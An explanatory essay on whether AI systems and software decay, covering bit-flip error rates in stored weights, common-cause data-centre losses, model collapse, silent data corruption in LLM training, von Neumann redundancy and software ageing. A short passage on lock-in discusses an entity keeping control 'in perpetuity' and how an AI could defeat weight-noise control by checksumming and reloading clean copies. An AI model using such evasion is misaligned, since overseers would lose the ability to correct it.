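An unprotected terabyte of data has about 120 bit flips a day. With three copies and majority voting, you would expect one wrong bit in total across 500 such files over a thousand years. Using five copies instead of three makes corruption about 20 billion times rarer.

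The daily reset matters as much as the copies. If the operator made three copies of the terabyte and took no vote until the thousand years were over, about 720 bits would be wrong, because two copies of the same bit would have had 365,000 days in which to flip. A vote once a year would reduce that to 0.7. Over a billion years without any refreshing, even an ideal error-correcting code would be impractical. Each bit would be wrong with a probability of 0.49999, and the capacity would have fallen to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the file would need more than four billion stored bits for each useful one.

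Finnveden then adds protection against accidents that destroy a whole site. He supposes that each of five sites has a 0.1% chance of losing its copy on any given day, about once in three years, and that someone notices and replaces the copy within a day. The chance of losing all five on one day is 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵, so the file has a 99.96% chance of surviving a billion years. This again depends on fast replacement. If inspectors came only once a month, each site would have about a 3% chance of losing its copy between visits. The average time until all five copies were lost between the same two visits would fall from 2.7 trillion years to about 3.5 million.

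Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites makes 25 copies. Storing everything this way would be a heavy burden for an institution, but storing a few crucial files is easy. Twenty-five copies of a one-terabyte file fit on one or two large hard disks, and more efficient error-correcting codes would need less space.

Finnveden's scheme also needs a working civilisation to supply electricity and replace hardware. He does not claim that a disk in a vault would last a billion years, and he points out that error correction does not help if the whole disk loses its magnetism.

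### When one event destroys every copy

Multiplying the five 0.001 chances together is valid only if the five sites fail independently. Suppose that one in a thousand of the accidents that hit a site is part of a larger event that destroys all five. The daily chance of losing everything is then one in a million instead of one in 10¹⁵, and the file lasts a million days on average, or about 2,700 years. At this rate it has a 69% chance of lasting 1,000 years, a 3% chance of lasting 10,000, and practically no chance of lasting a million. Reliability engineers call such an event a common-cause failure. More sites don't help if the same event reaches them too, and a better code doesn't help because it needs some surviving bits to recover the file.

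The figure of one in a million is only an example, and nobody has measured it. To match Finnveden's 99.96% over a billion years, events that destroy every copy would have to happen less often than once in 2.7 trillion years, which is about 200 times the age of the universe. No record of past accidents could establish that the rate is that low.

*AGI and Lock-in* allows for this by making an exception for worldwide catastrophes and intelligent action. Formation Research, a group that studies how harmful institutions might become permanent, quotes the exception but goes further, concluding that a digital entity could preserve its control of some domain "in its exact state without error in perpetuity". Storage theory does not support "in perpetuity", though 2,700 years would still be far too long to wait for anyone living under a harmful system.

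Formation Research also suggests weakening such a system by adding random noise to its weights while it runs. It warns that this would probably make the system worse at everything, including the tasks people want it to do well. A simpler problem is that a system with a recorded checksum and a clean copy of its weights could detect the noise and reload. To make the noise last, someone would have to control every copy as well, and anyone with that much control could switch the system off.

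Common causes are usually more ordinary than a worldwide catastrophe. On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon. According to a state audit reported in The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), two unlicensed firms were doing battery work without having turned off the power to the battery rack, and the government took 95 days to restore all its services. The fire also destroyed G-Drive, a storage service for government officials' working files. The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire* puts the loss at 858 terabytes, none of which was backed up.

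According to a Korean newspaper report on the audit, 김 (2026), *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*, the data centre had left G-Drive and the National Fire Agency's "big data" out of its backups because they were large and unstructured, so both are permanently lost. Of the 709 systems that the fire disabled, 237 had their backups in the same server room as the original storage. Only 54 had a disaster-recovery system, and the staff managed to use only seven of those.

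Most of the government's data survived. The centre's director told reporters at the time that there had been no significant loss apart from G-Drive and the backups for the day of the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily, although auditors later added the Fire Agency's data. The loss was large but physically avoidable. It happened because somebody had decided that the files were too big to copy. G-Drive held several hundred times as much data as a one-terabyte weight file, so size would be a weaker reason not to copy a model.

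In October 2026 the government announced its remedy, described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. It will run its 76 most important systems at two data centres each, and a centre in Gongju will replicate 121 of the Daejeon systems in real time. Live replication had already caused an argument when three cloud companies at another government centre, in Daegu, chose it over free space for backup tapes. In ZDNet Korea's *국정자원 "백업 포기 사실무근"…'실시간 무중단' 안전성 강화*, the companies and the data-centre agency defend the choice. They argue that staff usually carry tapes to another site only once a month, so a fire could destroy a month of records, and they see no benefit in running both methods.

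That reasoning suits tax records, which change every day, better than it suits weights. A finished weight file does not change, so a tape from last year is as good as a live copy. If an administrator deletes the original by mistake, or an intruder does so on purpose, the replication system may delete the live copy a moment later, but a tape on a shelf is unaffected. Keeping copies at distant sites protects against fire but not against a bad command that reaches every site. It also doesn't protect against the loss of an encryption key, which makes every copy useless even though every bit is intact.

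Each copy of a model's weights gives thieves another chance to steal them, so an AI developer has reason to keep few copies and guard them closely. These precautions also make the weights easier to lose.

### Archives that nobody touches

All of this assumes that somebody keeps reading and rewriting the file. A disk forgotten in a box doesn't get this maintenance. In the classic warning about this problem, *Ensuring the Longevity of Digital Information*, the computer scientist Jeff Rothenberg (1999) imagines grandchildren who find a CD in an attic in 2045, with a letter from 1995 explaining that the disc holds the key to a fortune. They can read the letter immediately, but to read the disc they need a working drive and software that can interpret the file.

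In 1995, Rothenberg gave practical lifetimes of 5 to 59 years for CDs, 2 to 30 for digital tape and 5 to 10 for magnetic disks. These figures are now out of date, and their wide ranges show how little people agreed even then. He thought decay was rarely the main problem, because any format would be obsolete within about five years, and he joked that digital information lasts "forever—or five years, whichever comes first". This was too pessimistic if "obsolete" means unreadable. Anyone can still buy a drive that reads CDs more than three decades later, because formats fall out of common use long before the last machine that can read them disappears.

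His deeper point, that a string of bits does not contain enough information for a reader to interpret it, still holds. The same eight bits can stand for a letter, a number, a sound or part of a picture. A note at the start of the file could explain the format, but the reader would need another note to explain how to read that one. At some point there has to be an explanation that a person can read without a machine, like the letter in the attic.

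A weight file can be preserved exactly and still be unusable if the information needed to interpret it is lost. The sixteen bits 0011111100000000 mean 0.5 in bfloat16 but 1.75 in float16, another common format. A person who recovered a terabyte of weights without error would still need to know their format, their order, what calculation to perform with them, and which number stood for which piece of text. This information fits in a few pages and a small program, but someone has to keep those too, and a checksum of the weights would not reveal that they were missing.

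Some recent storage materials last much longer than the ones on Rothenberg's list. Microsoft's Project Silica group reported in 2026 that it had written 4.8 terabytes with a laser into a piece of glass 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick. Ageing tests on a cheaper kind of glass suggested that the marks would last more than 10,000 years. One laser beam could write about 25 million bits a second, so a terabyte of weights would take three or four days. DNA is another candidate. In 2015 a group at ETH Zurich sealed DNA carrying 83 kilobytes of data in glass and heated it to 70 °C for a week, which the group judged equivalent to 2,000 years in the climate of central Europe. An error-correcting code then recovered the data without a mistake.

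Researchers estimate lifetimes such as 10,000 years by heating a sample, measuring how fast it degrades and extrapolating to normal temperatures. This method can miss damage that heat does not speed up. Glass and DNA archives also still need a description of the format and a machine that can read them, and, as with any other medium, a single disaster could destroy every copy if they are all in one building. Their advantage is that they can survive a few centuries of neglect, so they do not need an unbroken chain of caretakers. The model cannot run while it is stored, but it can be used again if someone can eventually read the archive and has a suitable computer.

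### Copying a model and training an imitation

An operator could also try to preserve a model by training a successor on its outputs, but this works much worse than copying the weights exactly. It is the only option for the analog devices that Hinton describes, whose knowledge is tied to one piece of hardware. Suppose that a model mentions an obscure fact in one answer out of 10,000. If its successor learns from 10,000 of its answers, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. Later generations cannot recover it if each learns only from the one before. Under the data-processing inequality, a rule of information theory, no generation in such a chain can contain more information about the original than its predecessor did, though an exact copy contains just as much.

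Shumailov and colleagues made the problem famous in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new data set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a passage that had begun with medieval church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. But when they kept a tenth of the original data in the training data, the models deteriorated only slightly.

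Much of the alarm that followed overlooked that second result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that most of the experiments had thrown away the old data at each step, which developers have no reason to do. They compared two policies in a simple case, fitting a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation's data replace the last, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so the hundredth model has a hundred times the error of the first. If the new data are added to the old, the nth generation learns from n data sets, and its own noise adds only about 1/n² of the first model's error. The total is then at most

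1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6

or about 1.64 times the first model's error, however many generations follow. Their experiments with small language models and image generators showed the same contrast. The work of Zenil and colleagues, in which a shrinking share of outside data is enough to prevent collapse, points in the same direction.

Even a successful chain of successors produces new models that do similar things, perhaps better, but with different weights and possibly different tendencies. Preserving the original model requires copying its file. The remedy for model collapse also depends on exact storage, because developers can keep adding to the original data only if they still have it.

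## How a running computation is kept correct

An exact copy of a model's weights is useful only if the processor running the model also calculates correctly. A processor can read the right numbers from memory, multiply them and return the wrong product. A checksum can't detect this error, because the operator has no earlier, correct answer to compare with the new one. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and reads each token back before choosing the next, so one wrong token can change everything after it. In training, the damage can last longer, because every step uses its results to change the weights. If an error changes them wrongly, the operator will save the wrong weights and record a checksum that matches them.

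The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, took up this problem in lectures that appeared in print in 1956. Computers then ran on vacuum tubes, which failed often. He assumed that each component gives a wrong output with some small probability ε every time it operates, independently of all the others. His first example was a one-bit memory whose output feeds back into its own input. If it starts out correct, the probability that it is correct after s cycles is

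1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ˢ / 2

With ε at one in a thousand, the memory has a 57% chance of being right after a thousand cycles, which is little better than a coin toss. This is a small example of the entropy argument. Von Neumann believed that error should have a thermodynamic theory, though he said his own treatment fell far short of one. Gács (1986) concludes that information held anywhere during a computation decays, so the machine has to maintain it actively.

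### Voting with unreliable parts

The simplest remedy is to run the same calculation on three machines and take the majority answer. But the part that counts the votes can fail too. If each machine is wrong with probability η and the voter fails with probability ε, the final answer is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

where 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two of the three machines are wrong. Suppose that η is 1% and ε is 0.1%. At least two machines are wrong 0.03% of the time, and the voter's own failures raise the total to 0.13%. The vote has removed about seven-eighths of the errors, and most of those left come from the voter.

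An engineer could then build three of these voting groups, put their answers to another vote, and so on. Whether this helps depends on how good the voters are. In each row below, the original machines are wrong 1% of the time:

| Voter's error rate | Errors after one vote | After two | After three | After many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 0.1005% | 0.1003% | 0.1003% |
| 8% | 8.0% | 9.5% | 10.1% | 10.7% |
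| 20% | 20.0% | 26.3% | 30.2% | 50% |

Repeated voting keeps errors in check only if each voter's own error rate, ε, is below one in six. The error rate of the result then settles somewhat above ε. It can't fall below ε, because nothing corrects the last voter's errors. If ε is one in six or higher, repeated voting eventually makes even a nearly certain answer no more reliable than a coin toss.

Voting in threes is also a ruinous way to build a whole computer. It triples the number of components for each further step in a chain of operations, so a chain of 160 steps would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ components. Von Neumann therefore proposed a design that never reduces an answer to a single wire:

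1. Each bit travels on a bundle of N wires. It counts as a 1 if at least 93% of them carry a 1, and as a 0 if at most 7% do.
2. N copies of each logic gate carry out each operation, one for each wire.
3. A restoring stage then shuffles the wires at random and replaces each one with the majority of three. If 5% of the wires were wrong, about 0.7% are wrong afterwards, plus whatever errors the voters add.
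4. The next operation starts from the restored bundle.

The shuffle matters because without it the same faulty wires could keep meeting in the same votes and preserve their mistake.

Von Neumann calculated error rates for a version made entirely of NAND gates, which are enough to build any logic circuit. Each gate has to fail less than about 1.07% of the time, and he assumed a failure rate of 0.5%. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each switching every five microseconds, would then need bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors. He called this impractical with the technology of the day. By his formula, the same computer would make an error every seven seconds with bundles of 10,000 wires, every 70 years with 20,000, and less than once in a million years with 25,000.

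This steep improvement limits the extra work that long computations need. A computation of w operations can fail if any one of them does, so each must fail with a probability well below 1/w. Doubling the bundle roughly squares the probability of failure, so the bundle size N only has to grow in proportion to log w, and the total work grows as w log w. In von Neumann's example, making a computation ten times longer adds about 1,200 wires to each bundle. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023), von Neumann argued for this overhead, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made the argument rigorous. *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023) gives the same logarithmic factor for von Neumann's circuits.

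If the components are good enough and fail independently, accumulated errors need not make a computation fail, however long it runs. A longer error-free run requires only slightly more redundancy per operation.

### Wrong answers that raise no alarm

Modern chips are so much more reliable than vacuum tubes that they don't need 14,000 copies of each wire. But some processors still return wrong results without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption. Two reports in 2021 brought the problem to wide attention. At Facebook (now Meta), Dixit and colleagues traced missing files to a processor that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. Software treated the 0 as the file's size and skipped the file. Tests across hundreds of thousands of Facebook's machines found hundreds of faulty processors. At Google, Hochschild and colleagues reported a few faulty cores (the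 calculating units in a processor) for every several thousand machines.

Training a large AI model uses so many chips for so long that even rare faults turn up regularly. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report that silent corruption caused six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training its language model Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips. That is one interruption for roughly every 400 years of running a single chip. Google estimated that a silent corruption event occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Both figures leave out corruption that nobody noticed.

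Ma and colleagues studied what real faults do to a model, using 15 servers that a cloud company had withdrawn for silent corruption. The company runs stress tests and a short training job with known correct results, and treats any different result as a sign of a fault. Some of the 15 servers had passed these tests when new and began to fail after they had been used to train models. The study does not give the size of the company's fleet, so it does not show how common faulty servers are.

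The researchers paired each faulty server with a healthy one, gave both the same instructions in the same order, and compared the results. In one test, three of the faulty servers made no errors, while the worst got 2.9% of the values wrong in one part of the calculation. Errors often came in bursts separated by long stretches of correct work. The researchers also compared the gradients, the lists of adjustments that training makes to the weights. Even the largest error was only 5.1% of the size of the correct gradient.

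When the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss, a measure of prediction error, was nearly the same on faulty and healthy servers. But the models' weights drifted steadily apart. They drifted at similar rates on most of the faulty servers, although some of these servers made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that an error only has to nudge training onto a different path, and the paths then separate without further errors.

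The researchers also fine-tuned an existing model, training it further for a particular task. Most models from the faulty servers did about as well as the one from the healthy server, and their answers differed from its answers no more than they would have if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one reading-comprehension task, a faulty server produced a model that scored 0% instead of 91%, because the loss had jumped near the end of training. When the loss jumped earlier, training had time to recover. Silent corruption therefore seldom ruins a model, but a developer who watches only the loss may not know that the model has changed.

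### Which flipped bits matter

Real faults are hard to reproduce, so most researchers flip bits on purpose. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) tested three language models on 13 tasks, flipping one bit per trial in either a weight or an intermediate result. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points on any task.

The effect of a flipped bit depended heavily on its position within the number. Most of the experiments used float16, which has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. On a set of yes-or-no questions, this flip cut one model's accuracy from 84% to 63%, while flips at every other position left it above 80%. Huang and colleagues found that bfloat16, which has eight exponent bits, was the most fragile of the formats they tested. Models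 that used whole numbers recovered best.

*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) flipped bits inside the chip's individual instructions and also found that flips in the lowest bits were almost harmless. Flips in the middle bits stopped the program with a detectable error in 17% to 33% of runs but rarely caused a silent error. A crash is easier to handle than a silent error because the operator knows to restart the program.

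The effect of a fault also depends on where in the network it occurs. A language model passes its data through a stack of similar blocks, and later blocks tend to dampen errors from earlier ones. Errors in the last three or four blocks have few blocks after them to dampen them, but the measured difference was small. On science questions, one model scored 81% to 82% with a fault in an early or middle block and about 80% with a fault in one of the last three. The type of calculation mattered more. In the last block, the most sensitive step was the one that compresses a long list of numbers into a shorter one, and a fault there cut accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 84% to 77%. Huang and colleagues think that compression concentrates an error and expansion dilutes it, which fits their results, but they compared only a handful of components.

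The harm an error does also depends on how long it lasts. A wrong calculation that does not change the current token usually has no effect on later ones, while a flipped weight affects every later token until someone reloads the correct value. On one set of programming problems, the models scored an average of 42% without faults, 40% after a wrong calculation while processing the problem, and 38% after a flipped weight at the same stage.

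Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, ran similar experiments on training. Again, only the exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss. The models were far more sensitive to errors in the backward pass, which calculates the gradient, than in the forward pass, which makes the predictions. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, add that forward-pass errors do cause lasting deviations when they occur in the calculation of which earlier tokens the model should attend to.

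Developers usually "clip" a gradient that is too long by multiplying it by the maximum length and dividing it by its actual length. This limits the harm from most corrupted gradients, but if a fault makes the length infinite, the division gives zero and the whole step's work is lost. When thousands of chips combine their gradients, one faulty chip could waste a step for all of them.

The frequency of the faults also mattered, though training, like the later blocks of a network, can absorb some error. Over 1,000 training steps, Altenbernd and colleagues got a loss of 4.30 both without faults and when they corrupted one step in a thousand. Corrupting one step in a hundred raised the loss to 4.33, one in ten to 4.77, and every step to 7.38. The higher rates are stress tests, far above anything operators have reported.

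### What operators do and what it costs

The common error-correcting codes that protect memory can miss three or more flipped bits in the same word, and memory codes do not catch mistakes made inside the processor. Operators therefore screen processors before putting them into service and again between jobs. But a training run can last for months, and a chip that develops a fault early may corrupt a lot of work before its next test.

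The main safeguard for the work itself is the checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and everything else needed to resume training. Saving too often wastes time, while saving too seldom means repeating more work after a fault. If each save takes time c, the operator saves every T, and a fault forces a return to the last checkpoint once every M on average, the fraction of time lost is about

c/T + T/(2M)

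because a fault strikes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when T = √(2cM). With a one-minute save and a fault every nine days, the rate at which silent corruption interrupted Llama 3, the operator should save about every 2 hours and 40 minutes, and would lose 1.2% of the time. (Chips that fail outright interrupt training more often, so real operators have reason to save more frequently.)

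The calculation assumes that the operator notices the fault immediately. If the corruption goes unnoticed for a day, every checkpoint from that day may contain it, and the operator has to restart from an earlier one. Losing an extra day in every nine would waste another 11% of the running time. Detecting faults quickly therefore matters much more than saving checkpoints often.

One way to detect errors is to use checksums within the calculation. Suppose that a processor multiplies the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the column (5, 6). The answers are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. Adding the rows first gives (4, 6), and multiplying that by the same column also gives 56. If a fault changes 39 to 43, the totals no longer agree. For large matrices this check takes much less work than repeating the multiplication. Researchers have tested it alongside several other protections:

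| Protection | Result with injected faults | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat a training step after a suspicious jump in the weight updates (Altenbernd and colleagues) | Loss returned to its fault-free level | About 1% more running time |
| Recalculate the attention step and monitor other signals in training (Xia and colleagues) | Training stayed close to a fault-free run | 1.65% to 6.76% more running time |
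| Checksums on the most sensitive multiplications (Huang and colleagues) | Recovered 80% to 90% of the lost accuracy | Checks on about 31% of the matrix arithmetic |
| Generate the first token twice and compare (Huang and colleagues) | Caught 82% of harmful faults | 3.4% longer wait for the first token |

These overheads are tiny compared with von Neumann's 14,000-fold duplication. He had to assume components that failed once in every 200 operations, with no reliable part to detect an error and trigger a repeat. Today's chips are right almost all the time, so operators can run a calculation once and repeat only the parts that look wrong.

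However, the results in the table may overstate how well the methods work, because the researchers chose which faults to inject. When Ma and colleagues tried checksums on servers with real faults, the checks did not detect the corruption reliably. Altenbernd and colleagues suggest that the defects lay outside the circuits that do the multiplication. Ma and colleagues conclude that repeating the calculation may in practice be the best way to detect corruption reliably, and they propose a way to do this in large training runs, which divide each batch of data among many groups of chips that hold the same model. One spare group could repeat the work of a different group at each step and compare gradients. With 128 groups, the spare would add less than 1% to the hardware and could check each group once every 128 steps. Google used spare machines in a similar way to look for faulty hardware while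 training Gemini.

### Faults that come back

Von Neumann admitted that his assumption of equal and independent error rates was unrealistic, because failures may depend on a component's inputs, history and surroundings. This fits the behavior of one of the faulty servers, which made far fewer errors when the researchers kept pausing it to compare results, probably because the pauses reduced its workload.

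Suppose that one chip in a thousand is defective and that a defective chip gets a certain calculation wrong 1% of the time. Across the whole fleet, the error rate is one in 100,000. An operator who runs the calculation three times and takes a vote may expect the independent-error formula to apply, which gives a failure rate of about 3 in 10 billion:

| How the operator runs the three calculations | Chance that the vote is wrong |
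|---|---|
| On three different chips | 3 in 10 billion |
| On one chip, with errors that strike at random | 3 in 10 million |
| On one chip, with the same error every time for the same inputs | 1 in 100,000 |

Voting does not help in the last case. Google's engineers found a core like this in 2021. It encrypted data incorrectly but decrypted its own output without any apparent error, so the damage showed only when another core tried to read the data.

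The evidence for repeating a training step also has this weakness. Altenbernd and colleagues turned the injected fault off before each repeat, so they did not test whether a defective chip would make the same mistake twice. They expect a real chip to give a different result the second time, because its scheduler will probably assign the work to its circuits differently. That seems plausible, but repeating the step on another chip would be safer.

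When faults recur, an operator can find the bad chip and remove it. If one chip in a thousand makes nearly all the errors, removing it does more good than any amount of voting among the others. *ReaLM* (2025), a study of ways to protect language models, excludes permanent faults on the grounds that they are relatively easy to detect. Intermittent faults are harder to detect, as with the three servers that passed one of Ma's tests without an error. Operators have to keep screening chips for as long as the chips are in use.

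A design flaw affects every chip that shares the design, even those with no physical defect. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions, because a table built into the chip had missing entries. Every chip with that table made the same mistakes, so three of them would have agreed on the wrong answer. To catch such an error, an operator has to compare results from processors of different designs, or use software that does the division in another way.

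## Whether software decays as it is changed

A program that is stored exactly and run correctly stays as its programmers wrote it, including its flaws. Yet programmers talk about old software as though it had worn out. In a 1994 lecture, *Software Aging*, the computer scientist David Parnas accepted the objection that software is mathematics, and that a theorem proved 200 years ago is just as true today, but he thought it was beside the point. He argued that software ages because its owners fail to update it as needs change, or damage its structure when they do. A program can also develop problems from running for too long, but Parnas considered this a separate issue that was easier to fix.

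### The same program in a changed world

Parnas built his first software product in 1960, for a Bendix computer. He said it would still do its job perfectly if he could find the machine, but nobody would use it, because people had come to expect menus and instant responses. Meir Lehman, whose law of increasing complexity allows for maintenance, described this kind of ageing in another law. People must keep adapting a program they use in the real world, or it will satisfy them less and less. Parnas's imaginary critic is right about programs that only have to meet a fixed mathematical specification, such as finding the largest number that divides two others, and Lehman did not apply his laws to them.

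Lehman (1985) put maintenance at up to 70% of the effort spent on a program over its life. He denied that poor foresight was the main reason for this work. Much of it goes into new features and better performance that users ask for, so the figure does not measure decay.

An owner who wants nothing new can avoid this kind of ageing by running the old software on a new machine through an emulator, a program that imitates the old computer. An AI system that only had to repeat last year's work could run unchanged for as long as someone supplied the hardware, but it would need changes to compete with newer systems or resist newly discovered attacks.

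### Changes that tangle the code

Parnas called the other kind of ageing "ignorant surgery". A large program usually starts from a simple design, which programmers need to know to see where each change belongs. Someone who does not know the design adds a feature wherever it seems to work. The next programmer then has to learn both the design and the exception to it. After enough of these changes, nobody understands the program, including its original designers.

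Lehman and his colleague Laszlo Belady found a pattern like this in successive releases of a large operating system. According to Brooks, the number of modules grew linearly, but the number that each release affected grew exponentially.

Repairs can make matters worse. Parnas reports cases in which each corrected error introduced, on average, more than one new error. Suppose that a program has 100 bugs and each fix introduces b new ones on average. If b is less than 1, the programmers need

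100 / (1 − b)

fixes to remove them all. That is 125 fixes if b is 0.2 and 1,000 if b is 0.9. If b is 1 or more, they can expect never to finish, and Parnas says that owners in this position often had to abandon the product or stop fixing bugs.

Designers can slow the damage by confining whatever is likely to change to a small part of the code, a method called information hiding. Documentation and reviews also help. Parnas still considered ageing inevitable, because designers cannot predict every change that someone will want. But he also described remedies, such as restructuring a whole family of programs or replacing a section that is beyond repair. In one case he asked an undergraduate to document a program that no longer worked and whose author had left the country. The student had to read every routine closely to do this and suggested some changes, after which the program worked again.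 Parnas's evidence is mostly experience of this kind, and it supports the claim that countering decay takes work better than the claim that such work always fails in the end.

### Programs that run too long

In February 1991, a Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds using a number that was too small by about one part in a million. After 100 hours of running, its clock was wrong by a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar searched the wrong place. Restarting the computer would have taken about a minute and reset the error.

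A more common fault is the memory leak, in which a program keeps reserving memory and fails to release it. Parnas compared it to kidney failure. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), by Jarred Sumner, gives an example from Bun, the widely used program he created for running and building JavaScript software. An old version of Bun leaked about 3 megabytes each time it built a certain project. It was using 1,914 megabytes after 500 builds and 6,745 after 2,000, so a computer with 8 gigabytes of memory would have run out after about 2,400 builds.

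In 1995, Yennun Huang and other researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories proposed "software rejuvenation", which means restarting a program on a schedule before it fails. This helps only if the risk of failure rises with running time. Suppose that a crash costs an hour and a planned restart costs two minutes:

| Chance of a crash | Time lost per day with no planned restarts | Time lost per day with a restart every three days |
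|---|---|---|
| 1% on the first day, 2% on the second, 3% on the third and so on | About 5 minutes | Just under 2 minutes |
| 1% every day | About 0.6 minutes | About 1.3 minutes |

Restarting works because the stored program has not aged, and the operator can often save any needed data beforehand. A restart does not fix tangled code, because it reloads the same code.

### Lanier's question

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *One Half a Manifesto* (Edge, 2000) that the difficulties of software counted against forecasts of a singularity. Forecasters such as Kurzweil relied heavily on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but Lanier objected that software had not kept up with hardware. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster but needed all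 night. He had more data to index, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of disk connections.

Lanier blamed much of the problem on software's brittleness. A small mistake can stop a program, so programmers have to fit each new piece exactly to the old code, and the old code accumulates. He joked that a Windows crash would probably save humanity from superintelligent robots.

Lanier then asked whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes, or because of something intrinsic to it. He supported the second answer with an analogy to evolution, but said the support was only metaphorical. Software and living things both build up layers that change at different speeds. Bacteria quickly evolve resistance to a drug, but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Some of his colleagues imagined that a neural network running on the Linux operating system might one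 day become clever enough to rewrite Linux itself. Lanier doubted it, because in every example he knew, a layer that could change fast could not change very much.

The analogy is a weak guide to what engineers can do. Evolution has no foresight, and every organism along the way has to survive, whereas an engineer can leave a program broken for a week while rebuilding it. Much of a modern AI system's ability is in its weights, which training adjusts automatically. The program that runs them can be fairly short, so unwieldy code has held back AI less than one would expect from Lanier's argument.

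### Hanson and Lemire

The economist Robin Hanson holds that systems that adapt to their circumstances tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt again. He sees this in brains, products, companies and legal systems as well as in software. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) imagines an economy of "ems", software copies of individual human brains. Hanson guessed that an em would become fragile with experience, and that after a few subjective centuries it would need to be replaced with a copy of a fresh scan of a young human. An em running at a thousand times human speed would reach 300 subjective years in less than four months.

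This remedy resembles a restart. If the guess is right, one mind can keep learning for only so long, but the stored scan has not aged, so its owner can start another mind from it whenever needed. The owner then loses the old mind's centuries of experience.

In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) restated the hypothesis as a law that every software system must decline, which is stronger than Hanson's "tend". If the law were true, an AI might have to limit how much it learned to last. Lemire's main counterexamples were the web server Apache and Linux, which Linus Torvalds wrote for one type of personal computer. By 2015 Linux had more than 20 million lines of code from over 14,000 programmers, ran much of the internet and was the basis of Android phones. Lemire thought that both programs had become more flexible with age, largely because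 they were modular. If a phone makes no sound, for example, the fault is probably in the few thousand lines that control the sound chip, and a programmer can ignore the millions of others.

Hanson answered in *Why Does Software Rot?* by distinguishing content from architecture. Content is whatever people can add or change without changing the rest of the system, such as a new sound driver for Linux, and architecture is everything else. The more content people fit to an architecture, the harder the architecture is to change. Hanson argued that Lemire's examples had lasted because their core architecture suited a stable problem. When a problem needs a different architecture, people mostly have to start again, which would explain why some companies were replacing Oracle's database software. Lemire had suggested that programmers start afresh partly because writing code is more fun than reading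 it, but Hanson thought they started afresh far too often for that to be the reason.

His answer risks becoming circular if we judge whether an architecture suited its problem by whether the system lasted. A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, pointed out that he was combining two problems. Programmers may spoil an architecture by adding special cases to support particular content, or the architecture may never have been flexible enough for a new task. Oracle looks like an example of the second problem. Its designers had not planned for thousands of servers in the cloud, so it could have failed there even if nobody had ever patched it.

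Another commenter argued that neural networks do not rot. A few random edits usually break a hand-written program, and so do most half-finished revisions. A network usually still works after small changes to its weights, so training can move it gradually towards a new task while reusing what it has already learned. The commenter blamed human mental decline on ageing cells, noting that muscle and liver cells decline too, although their tasks never change. If that is right, an em without ageing cells might not need replacing.

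Hanson replied that networks have less architecture than ordinary programs but still have some. That seems fair, since developers normally choose the number of layers before training and keep it fixed. He also said that networks had not yet dealt with the kind of complex system in which rot appears. Networks now write and modify large programs, but separate experiments are needed to show whether the networks themselves stay adaptable.

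In a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson offered an exception. Specialized species do seem to go extinct more easily, but generalist species have stayed adaptable over very long periods. If every species became less adaptable with each adaptation, life as a whole would have weakened and eventually died out. He suspects that preventing rot has always taken a large share of evolution's resources. He therefore expects non-rotting artificial systems to be expensive, and he doubts forecasts of a superintelligent mind that improves itself and rules forever. The exception still matters to the entropy argument because it means that adaptation does not always bring decay. Hanson still holds the general claim. The notes to a 2025 podcast interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, describe his view that refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) only delays the software's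 end.

### How to measure the age of a program

Lemire proposed a test of whether changes damage software. If they do, researchers should be able to measure a program's "age", and heavily modified software should age faster than software left alone. He expected the opposite. But comparing the two groups would be misleading, because people keep working on good programs, such as Linux and Apache, and abandon bad ones.

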